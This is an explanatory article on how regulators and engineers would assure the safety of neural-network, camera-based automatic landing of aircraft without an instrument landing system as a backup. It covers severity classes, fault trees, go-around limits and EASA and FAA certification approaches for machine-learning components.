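# Safety assurance of autonomous aircraft landing without instrument-landing backup

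## How aircraft land with and without an instrument landing system

Airliners have landed automatically since the late 1960s. An autopilot follows two radio beams from transmitters beside the runway, which together form the instrument landing system (ILS), while pilots supervise. Some experimental aircraft use a camera instead. A model trained on data, usually a neural network, locates the runway in the image, and a computer calculates the aircraft's position from the image. Such a learned landing system needs no ground transmitters, so it could bring automatic landing to airports that have none. But its errors are harder to predict than those of a radio receiver, so developers keep a backup, meaning anything that can prevent an accident when the learned system is wrong.

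Airbus and others have flown learned landing systems on test aircraft with pilots on board. Developers still restrict landings that rely on such a system without a backup to simulation. Safety assurance means showing in advance that a system is safe enough to use, and here the fairly narrow question is what evidence would justify removing the backup.

### Radio beams and decision heights

In an ILS, the localizer, a transmitter at the far end of the runway, sends the beam for left-right guidance. The glide slope transmitter, to one side of the runway near the touchdown area, sends the beam for vertical guidance, which marks a path descending at about 3 degrees. A receiver on the aircraft uses each signal to measure deviation from the correct path. According to *Chapter 1. Air Navigation*, part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for pilots, the localizer normally reaches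 18 nautical miles (33 km) and the glide path is 1.4 degrees thick. An angle of that size spans about 240 metres at 10 km and 24 metres at 1 km, so the guidance becomes finer as the aircraft gets closer.

Most ILS approaches end with a pilot looking for the runway. Europe's regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), defines the decision height in *CS AWO.B.CATIII.101 Applicability* (2022) as the wheel height by which the crew must abandon the approach unless they have adequate visual reference and judge the aircraft well placed to land. How low that height may be depends on the equipment, on the ground and in the aircraft. The FAA publishes these lowest limits, in which runway visual range is the distance a pilot can see along the runway:

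| ILS category | Decision height | Lowest runway visual range |
|---|---|---|
| I | 200 ft (60 m) | 2,400 ft, or 1,800 ft with extra lighting or cockpit aids |
| II | 100 ft (30 m) | 1,200 ft, or 1,000 ft with autoland or a head-up display |
| IIIa | below 100 ft, or none | 700 ft |
| IIIb | below 50 ft, or none | 150 ft |
| IIIc | none | no limit |

Regulators hold the ground station to two standards, which an ILS order from the FAA (2012) defines separately. Continuity is the probability of not losing the signal, and integrity is the probability of not radiating false guidance. For landings with no decision height, EASA sets the continuity objective at 1 − 2×10⁻⁶ and the integrity objective at 1 − 0.5×10⁻⁹, which allows a two-in-a-million chance of losing the signal but only a one-in-two-billion chance of radiating false guidance. The stricter integrity objective makes sense because a crew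 that loses its guidance knows it and can climb away, but gets no such warning when false guidance is presented as valid.

Vehicles and aircraft near the antennas distort ILS beams. Controllers keep those areas clear in poor weather, but when the cloud ceiling is at least 800 feet and visibility is at least two miles, the FAA provides this protection only if the crew asks for it.

Autoland means automatic control of the aircraft down to touchdown, whether or not any part of the control system is learned. In conventional autoland, the autopilot banks the aircraft to correct localizer deviation and pitches it to correct glide slope deviation, while an automatic throttle holds the speed. At around 50 feet, the autopilot begins the flare, raising the nose to slow the descent before the wheels touch. Under EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022), a touchdown is outside the limits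 if it is less than 60 metres or more than 823 metres past the threshold (the start of the runway), or if the outer landing gear is more than 21 metres from the centre line. On a runway 45 metres wide, the 21-metre limit is 1.5 metres from the edge.

Autoland systems differ in what they can do after a fault. A fail-passive system leaves the aircraft in trim and on its path, but the pilot has to take over. A fail-operational system completes the landing with its remaining parts. EASA describes one typical arrangement with three autopilots, so that if one fails, the other two can still check each other.

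### Satellite guidance and the airports without ILS

Few airports can justify the cost of the best equipment. *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, an article from Acubed, Airbus's research centre in California, reports that Airbus aircraft use nearly 4,000 airports. Fewer than 1,000 of them had any ILS, and fewer than 100 had the Category III version that permits a fully automatic landing in fog. The article is undated but comes from Airbus's first camera-landing project, which ran from 2018 to 2020, so the counts are at least six years old.

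The gap between landing with and without an ILS is smaller than it looks, because satellites now provide much of what an ILS provides. GPS alone is too imprecise in height, but the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) compares GPS signals with the known positions of 38 ground stations and broadcasts corrections from satellites across most of North America. An aircraft with a suitable receiver can then fly an LPV approach ("localizer performance with vertical guidance"), which looks to the pilot much like an ILS approach and can take the aircraft as low as 200 feet. The FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System* (2025) lists 4,210 LPV approaches at 2,033 US airports as of 2 October 2025, and 1,271 of those airports had no ILS. *FAA Navigation Programs Update* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that by 19 March 2026 the United States had 1,290 Category I ILS procedures and 4,985 satellite procedures, counting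 both LPV and a related type that gives only lateral guidance.

Landing without an ILS does not require machine learning. Pilots land by eye every day, and Garmin's emergency Autoland for light aircraft relies on satellite-guided approaches.

Satellite guidance also has gaps, which make up most of the case for a camera. An LPV approach guides the aircraft down to 200 feet at best, where the pilot must see the runway. The FAA's *SatNavNews* (2025) notes that terrain or obstacles rule out LPV approaches at some runways. Many Boeing 737s were also built without an LPV receiver, according to the working paper *SBAS to GBAS converter* (2025). Those 737s carry a receiver for the ground-based augmentation system (GBAS), in which reference stations at the airport correct the GPS signal. GBAS is the satellite method with published standards for Category II and III. But in *GBAS global developments*,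 Murphy (2026) counts only about ten stations worldwide approved for full Category I operations, reports no operational experience yet with the Category II and III standard, and says deployment has almost stopped.

Satellite guidance can also fail across its entire service area at once. In January 2026, a disturbance in the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper atmosphere, left WAAS without vertical guidance throughout its service area for an extended period. Lawrence explains that the FAA is keeping ILS at airports with airline service partly because of such outages. A camera depends on neither satellites nor ground transmitters. Airbus was seeking that independence when it presented its vision landing research in June 2026 as an additional source of position information. The research is still far from certification.

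### Inside a learned landing system

Most designs split the task into steps, starting with a network that finds the runway in each frame from a camera fixed to the aircraft. In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026), the network returns a set of candidates, each with a box around the supposed runway, a confidence score and the image coordinates of several keypoints, which are chosen points such as the four runway corners. Other designs find the keypoints in a separate step. In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023) retrained an existing object-detection network on 450 hand-labelled images from a flight simulator. They used it only to find the runway roughly, then located the corners by matching the picture against stored reference images.

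Precision matters more for the keypoints than for the box. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) describe a network that produces a coarse grid of scores for each keypoint. Software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to compute a weighted average position, whose resolution can be finer than a single pixel. The network also outputs a standard deviation for each coordinate, which estimates how large the error is likely to be.

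The next step needs no learning. The real positions of the runway corners are known from surveys, so for any trial pose (position and orientation of the aircraft relative to the runway) ordinary camera geometry fixes where the corners would appear in the image. The computer searches for the pose that best reproduces what the network reported:

$$(\hat{p},\hat{R})=\arg\min_{p,R}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{\lVert y_i-\mathrm{project}(\xi_i;\,p,R)\rVert^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

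Here $p$ is the position, $R$ is the orientation, $\xi_i$ is the surveyed location of keypoint $i$, $y_i$ is its reported place in the image, and $\sigma_i$ is its expected error (taken here as equal in both directions). Keypoints with larger expected errors count for less. A pose has six unknowns and each keypoint supplies two measurements, so four corners give eight measurements, and the two extra allow a consistency check. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) calculates the uncertainty of the pose from the uncertainty of each keypoint.

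Valentin and colleagues point out that at low altitude, small errors in the image produce large errors in the estimated pose. The runway corners also leave the image, so Shoouri and colleagues switch to the painted aiming-point markings for the last 20 metres before the runway.

Acubed's early network estimated distance and the two ILS-style deviations directly from the image, without calculating a pose. In simulated images, its distance estimates were typically within a few percent of the true values. The angles were harder because an error of 0.1 degrees is large when the glide slope's range is 0.7 degrees either way.

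The position from a single frame is too noisy to steer by, so it goes into a Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the aircraft's motion from its previous state and combines the prediction with each new measurement, weighting each by its stated uncertainty. According to *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026), the filter gives too much weight to bad camera positions if the network understates its errors; if the network overstates them, the camera contributes little. The filter also uses other sensors. Shoouri and colleagues took height from the barometer because they found their camera-based altitude unreliable.

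For guidance, flare and touchdown, a camera system can use methods from conventional autoland. Kraïem, Cassaro and colleagues (2024), in *A vision-based control solution for autonomous approach and landing of an airliner*, convert the estimated position into the same two deviations that an ILS receiver would provide, so that an already certified autopilot could use them. At 50 feet, the system adds a flare term to the pitch command. Its image processing uses edge filters and line fitting without a neural network, so "vision-based" does not always mean "learned". In simulated landings of a Boeing 747 at Toulouse in clear daylight, the sideways error had a standard deviation of about 0.1 metres, and the vertical error averaged 0.8 metres. In darker images, the sideways error approached 2 metres far from the runway, and touchdowns were up to about 3 metres off the centre line.

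Those are good numbers, but the test had a backup that no aircraft has. Whenever the image processing lost the runway, the simulator supplied the aircraft's true position and the landing continued.

The conditions were also narrow, as in most such tests. Shoouri and colleagues simulated the last 800 metres of an approach to one runway in Ann Arbor, Michigan, without wind. A developer who wants approval has to write such limits down as an operational design domain, which lists the runway types, weather, light and approach angles in which the system is meant to work. Many of these limits depend on the training data. A network trained only on sunny images might struggle with clouds, Acubed cautions, and one trained on a single runway will fail to generalise to others. Fog is another limit, because an ordinary camera needs roughly the same visibility as a pilot. In the near term, a learned system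 is therefore more likely to bring autoland to unequipped airports in fair weather than to replace Category III equipment in fog.

### Three kinds of backup

If, on final approach, the network places the whole runway 30 metres to the left of its true position with high confidence, the outcome depends on which backup the aircraft has.

With an independent guidance source, such as a working ILS, the two positions differ by 30 metres, which reveals the fault, and the ILS also provides a correct path to follow. The disagreement alone does not show which source is wrong, but the ILS has a known integrity and the network does not, so it is easy to choose the ILS. The choice is harder if the second source is GPS and the Kalman filter has already blended it with the camera's output, because the two are then no longer independent.

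A runtime monitor checks outputs during flight and rejects any that appear untrustworthy. Valentin and colleagues' monitor tests whether the reported corners fit the known shape of the runway. They added it because the uncertainty a network reports is unreliable in unfamiliar conditions, where it can be low even when the output is wrong. The monitor would reject an output with a single misplaced corner, but it would probably miss the 30-metre error, because shifting the whole runway doesn't change its shape. Even a perfect monitor only removes misleading guidance without providing a path to fly, so something else has to take over.

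A pilot can notice that the aircraft is not lined up and then land by hand or climb away. This takes attention, time and a view of the runway, but low sun or haze that spoils the camera image may also hide the runway from the pilot. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event defeats two safeguards that were assumed to fail independently.

Some proposals instead use the camera as the backup. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* presents vision-based landing as redundancy for times when GPS or ILS is degraded or unavailable. The camera usually has a smaller role in this arrangement than it would if it replaced the ILS. But if the ILS and satellite guidance both fail, the camera has no independent guidance to back it up, and only a monitor or a pilot can catch its mistakes.

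### The go-around

A bad approach usually ends in a go-around, in which the crew or the autopilot adds power, stops the descent and climbs away for another attempt. At 1,000 feet this is routine. An airliner descending at 3 degrees and 140 knots loses about 12 feet every second, so it reaches the runway about 16 seconds after passing 200 feet. A fault at 50 feet leaves about four seconds, or slightly more because the flare slows the descent. In that time the monitor or the pilot has to detect the error, the pilot or the automation has to decide to go around, and the aircraft has to stop descending. The aircraft keeps losing height while the engines build up thrust. EASA asks manufacturers to measure that height loss, typically with ten go-arounds in flight and more in simulation.

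EASA requires that aircraft approved for Category III be able to go around safely from any point down to touchdown. A safe go-around may include touching the runway, and the same rules cover what manufacturers should consider if that happens. *Baulked Landing*, a guidance note for flight crew, corrects the common belief that certification guarantees a go-around without ground contact from any height. There is no such guarantee once the aircraft is below about 50 feet with its engines at idle and its speed falling.

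Conventional autoland handles system failures during landing with an alert height, which EASA sets at 100 feet or more. Above it, a failure in one of the required redundant systems normally means a go-around. Below it, the crew ignores the failure and continues, because a fail-operational system still has enough working parts to land the aircraft, and landing is safer than climbing away. A learned system without a backup has nothing left to complete the landing if it fails. If a monitor rejects its output at 40 feet, the aircraft has no landing guidance and no assured way to climb away without touching the runway.

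## How the consequences of a landing failure are weighed

Engineers have to decide how bad each possible failure would be before they can judge a camera, a network or a backup. Authorities allow minor failures to occur fairly often but catastrophic ones almost never, so the severity engineers assign to a failure determines how reliable a landing system has to be and how much evidence its developer has to produce.

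A functional hazard assessment starts from a landing system's functions, such as supplying the aircraft's position relative to the runway, rather than its equipment. Engineers list the ways each function can fail, work out what each failure would do to the aircraft, crew and passengers at the worst moment of the flight, and assign it a severity class. They then check whether a proposed design could meet the targets that follow from these classes and, much later, whether the finished system does. In *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a master's thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, Dalla Corte (2026) concludes that machine learning changes nothing in the assessment of the whole aircraft, since a wrong position near the ground does the same damage whether it comes from a radio receiver or a neural network.

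### Severity classes and their targets

The classes and probabilities below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which applies to airliners and other transport aircraft. The last column gives the assurance level, which is how rigorously a component must be developed. Industry guidelines tie these levels to the same classes.

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
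|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ ("probable") | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, a less efficient crew, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ ("remote") | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too busy to rely on, a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ ("extremely remote") | B |
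| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ ("extremely improbable") | A |

A failure is catastrophic if it causes multiple deaths, and two deaths count as multiple. A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing is also catastrophic, unless more specific guidance defines it otherwise.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That allowed a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. They assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided this rate equally among them, which left 10⁻⁹ for each, or one failure in a billion hours (more than 1,100 lifetimes of 100 years).

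Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, observe that the actual rate of fatal airline accidents is within a factor of 10 to 100 of this target. The comparison slightly understates how strict the target is, because the accident rate covers every cause, while the 10⁻⁹ target covers one failure condition. A landing system that failed catastrophically at 10⁻⁷ per hour might look about as safe as flying in general, but it would use up the entire allowance shared by all the aircraft's systems.

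The FAA requires more than meeting the numerical probability target. It does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. It also rejects a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ if experience indicates that the failure can occur. It does accept that such calculations are imprecise, and for the two strictest targets it allows a result within a factor of three.

Failure probabilities suit hardware, which breaks at random. A mistake in ordinary software produces the same wrong result whenever the same inputs recur, so engineers don't assign it a failure probability and rely on the software's assurance level instead. At level A, for example, people who did not write the software have to verify it.

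A neural network fits neither treatment well. It can give a wrong answer with no broken part and no mistake in its code, and testers can measure how often it does so. Dalla Corte therefore sets a separate limit on the network's errors. If a misleading output is classed as major, up to 5% of outputs, less a margin for the difference between test data and new data, may be wrong by more than 0.2 nautical miles (370 metres, or about eight runway widths). The hardware that runs the network must meet a failure limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour. Such a loose limit on the network's errors is defensible only because the network advises a pilot in clear daylight.

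Targets are looser for small aircraft because regulators derived them from a worse accident record. The FAA's *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011), which is still active, applies the Concorde calculation to single-engine aircraft under 6,000 pounds (2,700 kg). These had about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in restricted visibility. The FAA attributed a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems and assumed ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, which gives a target of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour for each condition. Heavier small aircraft have stricter targets.

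For slow aeroplanes in the lowest certification level that fly only by sight in daylight, ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Safety Assessment of Systems and Equipment in Small Aircraft* (2026) covers only systems with hazardous or catastrophic failure conditions. It would still cover a learned system that lands the aircraft by itself. But the permitted probability of failure could be a thousand times higher than for an airliner, which is a good reason to expect the first approvals on light aircraft.

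### From flight hours to landings

The targets are rates per flight hour, but a landing occupies only the last minutes of a flight. Suppose a landing system has a 10⁻⁸ probability of failing catastrophically on each landing. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, that would be 10⁻⁹ per hour and would appear to meet the target. On one-hour flights, the same system would miss the target by a factor of ten.

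When a failure matters only in one phase of flight, the FAA requires the developer to calculate its probability per flight and divide by one hour, whatever the real length of the flight. This prevents a long flight from making the failure rate look lower. A target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour therefore becomes 10⁻⁹ per flight. The FAA's accepted figure for go-arounds is only 7 in 10,000 flights, so few flights make more than one approach, and the target per approach is almost the same.

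Converting a failure rate per image into one per approach is harder. From 1,000 feet, an airliner takes about 80 seconds to reach the runway, so a camera taking five images a second would record 400 images. Suppose a network misplaces the runway in one image out of 10,000. If the errors are scattered, there is one bad image in every 25 approaches on average, and the Kalman filter will probably smooth it away. But if the errors cluster so that every image in an approach is bad, the aircraft misses the runway in one approach out of 10,000. Some clustering is likely because successive images show the same runway in the same light. Dalla Corte lists such correlations among the uncertainties of a learned system and leaves the conversion to a failure rate per flight hour for future work.

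### Lost guidance and misleading guidance

Existing hazard assessments usually treat misleading guidance as worse than lost guidance. The FAA's sample assessment for light aircraft rates losing the display of steering commands on a Category I approach as minor, because the pilot recognises the loss and uses other instruments. It rates misleading commands as major, because the pilot may follow them for a while.

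In the same sample, the severity of a malfunction depends heavily on the system's authority, meaning how far it can move the controls. Losing the autopilot with a warning is a minor failure. An autopilot malfunction is major if the autopilot has limited authority over a single axis, such as roll, hazardous if it has limited authority over several axes, and catastrophic if its authority is unlimited.

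Dalla Corte applied the method to a learned system for helicopters. A network predicts how the helicopter's latitude and longitude will change over the next ten seconds, and a cockpit display shows the pilot a correction towards the runway centre line. The system cannot move the controls, works only in daylight and good visibility, and stops at 50 feet. Dalla Corte classed loss of guidance as minor, even when the crew gets no warning, and misleading guidance as major. The monitor that screens the network's inputs can cause loss of guidance by blocking good data, or misleading guidance by letting unsuitable data through.

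*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) gives a notional assessment of a system closer to full automation. Durand and Dubois worked at Xwing, a company developing autonomous aircraft. The assessment classes an erroneous pitch angle (how far the nose points up or down) as catastrophic, with a probability limit of 10⁻⁹ per approach, and an erroneous latitude as hazardous, with a limit of 10⁻⁷. It classes failure to detect the runway, which is the network's task, as only major, with a limit of 10⁻⁴ per approach, ten times looser than the FAA's figure for major failures.

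A low class for the network is reasonable if conventional software bounds and monitors its output, as Durand and colleagues assume. But their example omits the more dangerous case, in which the network detects the runway in the wrong place.

None of these assessments covers a network that steers an airliner to touchdown. The classification below is illustrative, and a developer would have to support each entry with simulator or flight tests.

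| Situation | Guidance lost, with a warning | Guidance misleading, without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ft, clear air, pilot watching the runway | Minor | Major |
| 1,000 ft, fog, pilot cannot see the runway | Minor or major | Major if the pilot must see the runway by 200 ft, otherwise catastrophic |
| 1,000 ft, clear air, no pilot | Major | Catastrophic |
| Flare, clear air, pilot watching the runway | Major | Hazardous or catastrophic |
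| Flare, fog, pilot cannot see the runway | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Flare, clear air, no pilot | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |

Losing guidance at 1,000 feet is not very dangerous in any weather, because the crew or the autopilot can climb away using instruments that don't depend on the runway's position. Misleading guidance at the same height is dangerous only if it lasts until touchdown, so its severity class depends on whether anything will detect the error before then. A decision height of 200 feet provides such a check. Without a decision height or a pilot, an error that starts at 1,000 feet can continue to the ground.

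A camera's largest position errors also tend to occur far from the runway. Valentin and colleagues note that a runway may be less than ten pixels wide from several kilometres away. At that range, a keypoint error of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the approach path. On a 3-degree path, an along-track error of 300 metres corresponds to a height error of about 16 metres. There is time to correct that at 1,000 feet, but in the flare it would be larger than the aircraft's height above the runway.

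In the flare, lost guidance becomes serious too, because the aircraft may be unable to climb away without touching the ground. Inertial sensors, which track the aircraft's motion without outside reference, could perhaps update the last good position through the final seconds. A developer who demonstrated this might justify a lower severity class for lost guidance. The sensors would not help with misleading guidance, because they would start from a position that was already wrong.

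The FAA usually doesn't let a developer reduce the calculated probability of a failure by multiplying it by the probability of weather in which the aircraft is designed to operate, and it names Category III conditions as an example. For an aircraft designed to land in fog, the calculation therefore assumes that fog is always present, even though it is rare at most airports. A developer can avoid this assumption by excluding fog from the operational design domain, but then has to show that the system won't continue an approach when fog appears unexpectedly.

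### One error with and without a backup

If a network places an entire 45-metre-wide runway 30 metres to the left of its true position, the centre line it predicts lies 7.5 metres beyond the real left edge, so an aircraft that follows that line will land on the grass.

An error in the network's output has no safety effect if an ILS steers the aircraft and the output is only recorded for later study. If the network advises a pilot who is flying by hand in clear daylight, the error would be major under Dalla Corte's classification. If the network steers the aircraft while an independent ILS checks it, the disagreement triggers a warning and a go-around, which is minor or major depending on the height. If the only backup is a pilot watching the landing, the error is major if it shows early and at least hazardous if it appears in the flare, and with no backup at all it is catastrophic.

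Even when the network, the image and the error are the same, moving a failure from the major class to the catastrophic class cuts its permitted probability by a factor of 10,000 and raises the assurance level from C to A. These stricter requirements are the main reason developers restrict landings without a backup to simulation.

The FAA accepts this kind of reasoning in principle. It treats a failure as less severe if a similar system keeps working, provided that the failure doesn't affect that system as well. It also gives credit for a crew that can recognise a failure and respond, but doesn't accept this as a substitute for adequate design.

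### How much credit a pilot's takeover deserves

According to the FAA, a developer who wants to count on the pilot to handle a fault has to show that the aircraft indicates the fault under all the relevant conditions, that the crew will recognise the indication, and that they have a reasonable chance of responding correctly and in time without exceptional skill or strength. Engineers, pilots and human-factors specialists make this judgement together, sometimes using simulator or flight tests.

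The safety analysis does not assign a probability to the crew's response, because the FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of a crew error. If the crew can recognise the indication of a failure and the workload is acceptable, the analysis assumes that they respond correctly. Otherwise, the developer has to change the task or the system. A developer therefore can't take partial credit for the pilots by claiming that they would catch, say, 99% of the network's errors and multiplying the failure rate by 0.01.

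Relying on the pilot to notice misleading guidance works reasonably well at 1,000 feet in clear air, where the pilot has over a minute to see that the aircraft is lined up with the grass. It works badly near the ground, because at 50 feet the pilot has only about four seconds to notice the error without any warning. No airliner can move 30 metres sideways in that time, so the only remedy is a go-around. Full credit for the pilot catching the error is hard to defend at this height, but the FAA's method allows only full credit or none.

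Lost guidance is easier for the pilot to handle, and Europe's rules for conventional autoland reflect this. For a fail-passive system, which hands control to the pilot after a fault, EASA (2022) allows the automatic landing capability to fail below the decision height up to once in a thousand approaches, but the manufacturer has to demonstrate safe manual landings and go-arounds after such a loss. The number of manual landings in the demonstration depends on how likely the loss is.

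EASA is far stricter about faults that push the aircraft off its path. Unless such a fault is extremely remote, the system must detect and neutralise it automatically before it significantly affects the aircraft's trim, flight path or attitude. So EASA relies on the pilot to take over a correctly positioned aircraft when the automation stops, but not to notice that the automation is flying to the wrong place.

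### What European rules demand of automatic landing

A fail-operational system must be able to complete the landing after a fault, so EASA sets a stricter limit on the probability of total loss of the landing system below the alert height. Such a loss must be extremely remote, with a probability of about 10⁻⁷. If a first failure removes the system's fail-operational capability, it must continue as a fail-passive system.

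In the severity table, 10⁻⁷ is the limit for a hazardous failure rather than a catastrophic one. The failure is presumably classed as hazardous because the crew may still be able to land or climb away by hand. With nobody on board, a total loss of function in the flare is probably catastrophic, and the limit becomes 10⁻⁹. Removing the pilot could therefore make the requirement a hundred times stricter, even for conventional autoland without machine learning.

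EASA also requires manufacturers to consider failures of the ILS ground station together with those of the autopilot, and a complete shutdown of the station must not disable the automatic go-around. In a learned landing system, the camera and the network take the station's place. By analogy, a camera failure should not disable the automatic go-around, so the go-around can't depend on a position from the camera.

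The touchdown limits add an accuracy requirement. For conventional autoland, engineers can largely separate how accurately a working system lands from how often its parts fail. This separation doesn't hold for a network, because the 30-metre error occurs when the network is working properly, yet it both breaks the touchdown limit and counts as misleading guidance.

### A fault tree for the camera and its cross-check

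Engineers draw a fault tree to determine whether a backup reduces the risk enough. The tree works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. For example, a network may steer the aircraft while an independent source checks its position, and the aircraft goes around if the two disagree. An accident can then happen only if the network gives a misleading output and the check misses it.

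The following numbers are invented for illustration. Misleading output occurs in 10⁻⁴ of approaches, or one in 10,000, and the check misses 10⁻⁵ of those cases. If the two events are independent, the probability of an accident is the product:

$$10^{-4}\times10^{-5}=10^{-9}$$

The design meets the target for catastrophic failures, although neither of its two parts comes close alone. Conventional aircraft achieve such low failure probabilities in the same way, and this is the strongest argument for keeping a backup.

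Now suppose that 1% of the network's errors are common-cause failures, which also defeat the check. Let $p$ be the probability of misleading output, $q$ the probability that the check misses an ordinary error, and $c$ the share of errors that defeat both:

$$P=p\,[\,c+(1-c)\,q\,]$$

With $c=0.01$, the result is about 10⁻⁶, or one accident in a million approaches, which is a thousand times worse than the target. Even a check that caught every ordinary error would leave the result at 10⁻⁶. Even with the factor of three that the FAA accepts, $c$ can be no more than about 2 in 100,000.

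A backup's independence matters more than its quality, and independence is difficult to show for a camera. Low sun could make the main system and its backup fail together. An outdated database entry for the runway's position can cause errors in both the calculation of the aircraft's pose and a monitor that uses the same entry. Two networks trained on similar images may both misclassify the same taxiway as a runway. Dalla Corte cites EASA guidance that developers who duplicate a learned function should check that the errors of the two copies are uncorrelated.

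The FAA recommends several ways to look for a single cause that could make multiple systems fail. Engineers examine each zone of the aircraft for equipment that one local event could damage, study outside events such as lightning and bird strikes, and look for shared mistakes in specification, design, manufacture and maintenance. These methods were developed for conventional systems, where engineers can usually trace how a fault would spread. Nobody can yet list all the scenes that would mislead a particular neural network.

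The FAA treats failures that a developer cannot show to be independent as a single failure, and no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable. If those failures would together be catastrophic, the design is unacceptable even if their calculated probability is 10⁻⁹.

Independence between parts normally also allows engineers to develop each one to a lower assurance level than the whole function would need. According to Dalla Corte, learned components do not yet qualify for this reduction.

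The check's software can also stop comparing positions without anyone noticing, and the aircraft may then fly for weeks with no working backup. When a hidden failure and one further failure would together be catastrophic, the FAA limits the probability of the hidden failure to 1 in 1,000. It also limits the remaining risk, once the hidden failure is present, to about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The network in the example produces misleading output in 10⁻⁴ of approaches, ten times too often. The developer would have to improve the network or have the aircraft test the check before every flight, so that a failure could not go unnoticed from one flight to the next.

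## What certification authorities accept so far

A neural network that lands an airliner with no backup would have to meet assurance level A, because its failure could be catastrophic. Neither EASA nor the FAA has an agreed way to approve a learned component at level A or the next level down, B. Both are still working out how to approve less critical components, whose errors would give the pilot some extra work or slightly reduce the safety margin.

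### Why conventional software assurance fits networks badly

Developers of airliner software follow a standard called DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. They write down what the software must do, break those requirements into smaller ones until a programmer can turn each into code, and test the code against the requirements. The method assumes that a person decided in advance how the software should behave.

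Nobody makes those decisions in detail for a neural network. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describes the resulting problems from the manufacturers' side. One problem is traceability. In ordinary autoland software, an engineer can trace the requirement to begin the flare at 50 feet to particular lines of code, and any line back to the requirement it serves, so code that serves no requirement stands out. A network's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. There may be millions of them, and no single weight stands for "ignore taxiways". A reviewer reading the weights won't notice if the network has learned to find a runway partly by the hangar next to it.

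Test coverage also fails to show how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. Testers of ordinary software record which parts of the code their tests have run, so they can see if no test has run the branch that handles a broken height sensor. A network has no such branches. Every image passes through the same sequence of calculations, and all the neurons (the network's simple computing units) take part to some degree. A single photograph of one runway on a sunny afternoon can therefore give 100% coverage.

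The requirements are also incomplete, because nobody can fully describe what a runway looks like. The training images serve as the description instead, so a gap in the images is in effect a gap in the requirements. The network's output can also change slightly because developers train it on powerful computers with one set of software tools, then run it on a small aircraft computer with another.

Bezzecchi and colleagues add that a trained network responds consistently to similar inputs rather than randomly. Testing it is therefore still worthwhile. But nobody can predict which images the network will treat as similar, so a good result on one wet runway at dusk may not carry over to another.

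In 2021 a joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, the European and American bodies that write many aviation standards, published a statement of these concerns and concluded that the existing methods were insufficient on their own. The authorities have therefore kept the conventional process and added to it.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA calls the addition learning assurance. It consists of planned activities that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a training process, so that the trained model meets its requirements and works on data it was not trained on.

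Engineers usually draw the conventional process as a V. Requirements run down the left side, from the whole aircraft to the single component, and tests run up the right side, each level opposite the requirements it checks. Machine learning adds another V, which makes a W. In the joint committee's version, the first V produces a trained model and the second puts that model on the aircraft. For a network that finds runway corners, the steps would be roughly these:

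1. Engineers decide what the learned part of the system must do, how accurately, and in which operational design domain. The learned part includes the processing of the network's inputs and outputs as well as the network. EASA and the committee call the whole package a machine learning constituent.
2. Developers specify what the data must contain. They collect images, label the corners, check the labels, look for gaps and divide the images into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
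3. They train the network and record every step, so that an investigator can later find out which images and settings produced the version on the aircraft.
4. They test the trained network on images that played no part in training, including difficult ones and ones with added noise. EASA also asks for a numerical bound on how much worse the network could do on new data. Dalla Corte subtracted a margin of this kind from the 5% error limit for the helicopter display.
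5. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not degraded it. Rounding the weights to save memory, for example, might move a reported corner by a pixel.
6. They test the constituent on the real hardware, and then the complete landing system, against the requirements from the first step.

The network doesn't change after that. If the manufacturer wants to move it to a different computer, engineers have to work out which steps to repeat.

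Software engineers can show that their code correctly carries out its instructions, and hardware engineers can do the same for the chip, but neither check shows that the converted network on the aircraft still behaves like the one the developers tested. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, only a test of the integrated system can show this.

The safety case for a neural network depends mostly on its data. Engineers of conventional software can trace each line of code to a requirement, but developers of a network have to argue that their images represent every condition the aircraft will meet. EASA wants evidence that the operational design domain contains no safety gaps. It suggests dividing the domain into small boxes, each a combination of narrow ranges of parameters such as distance, angle and light, and checking that every box contains enough data. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable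 ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) calls this a significant engineering hurdle because the number of boxes grows so fast as parameters are added. Ten parameters, each split into ten ranges, produce ten billion boxes. A camera taking five images a second would need more than 60 years to put one image in each.

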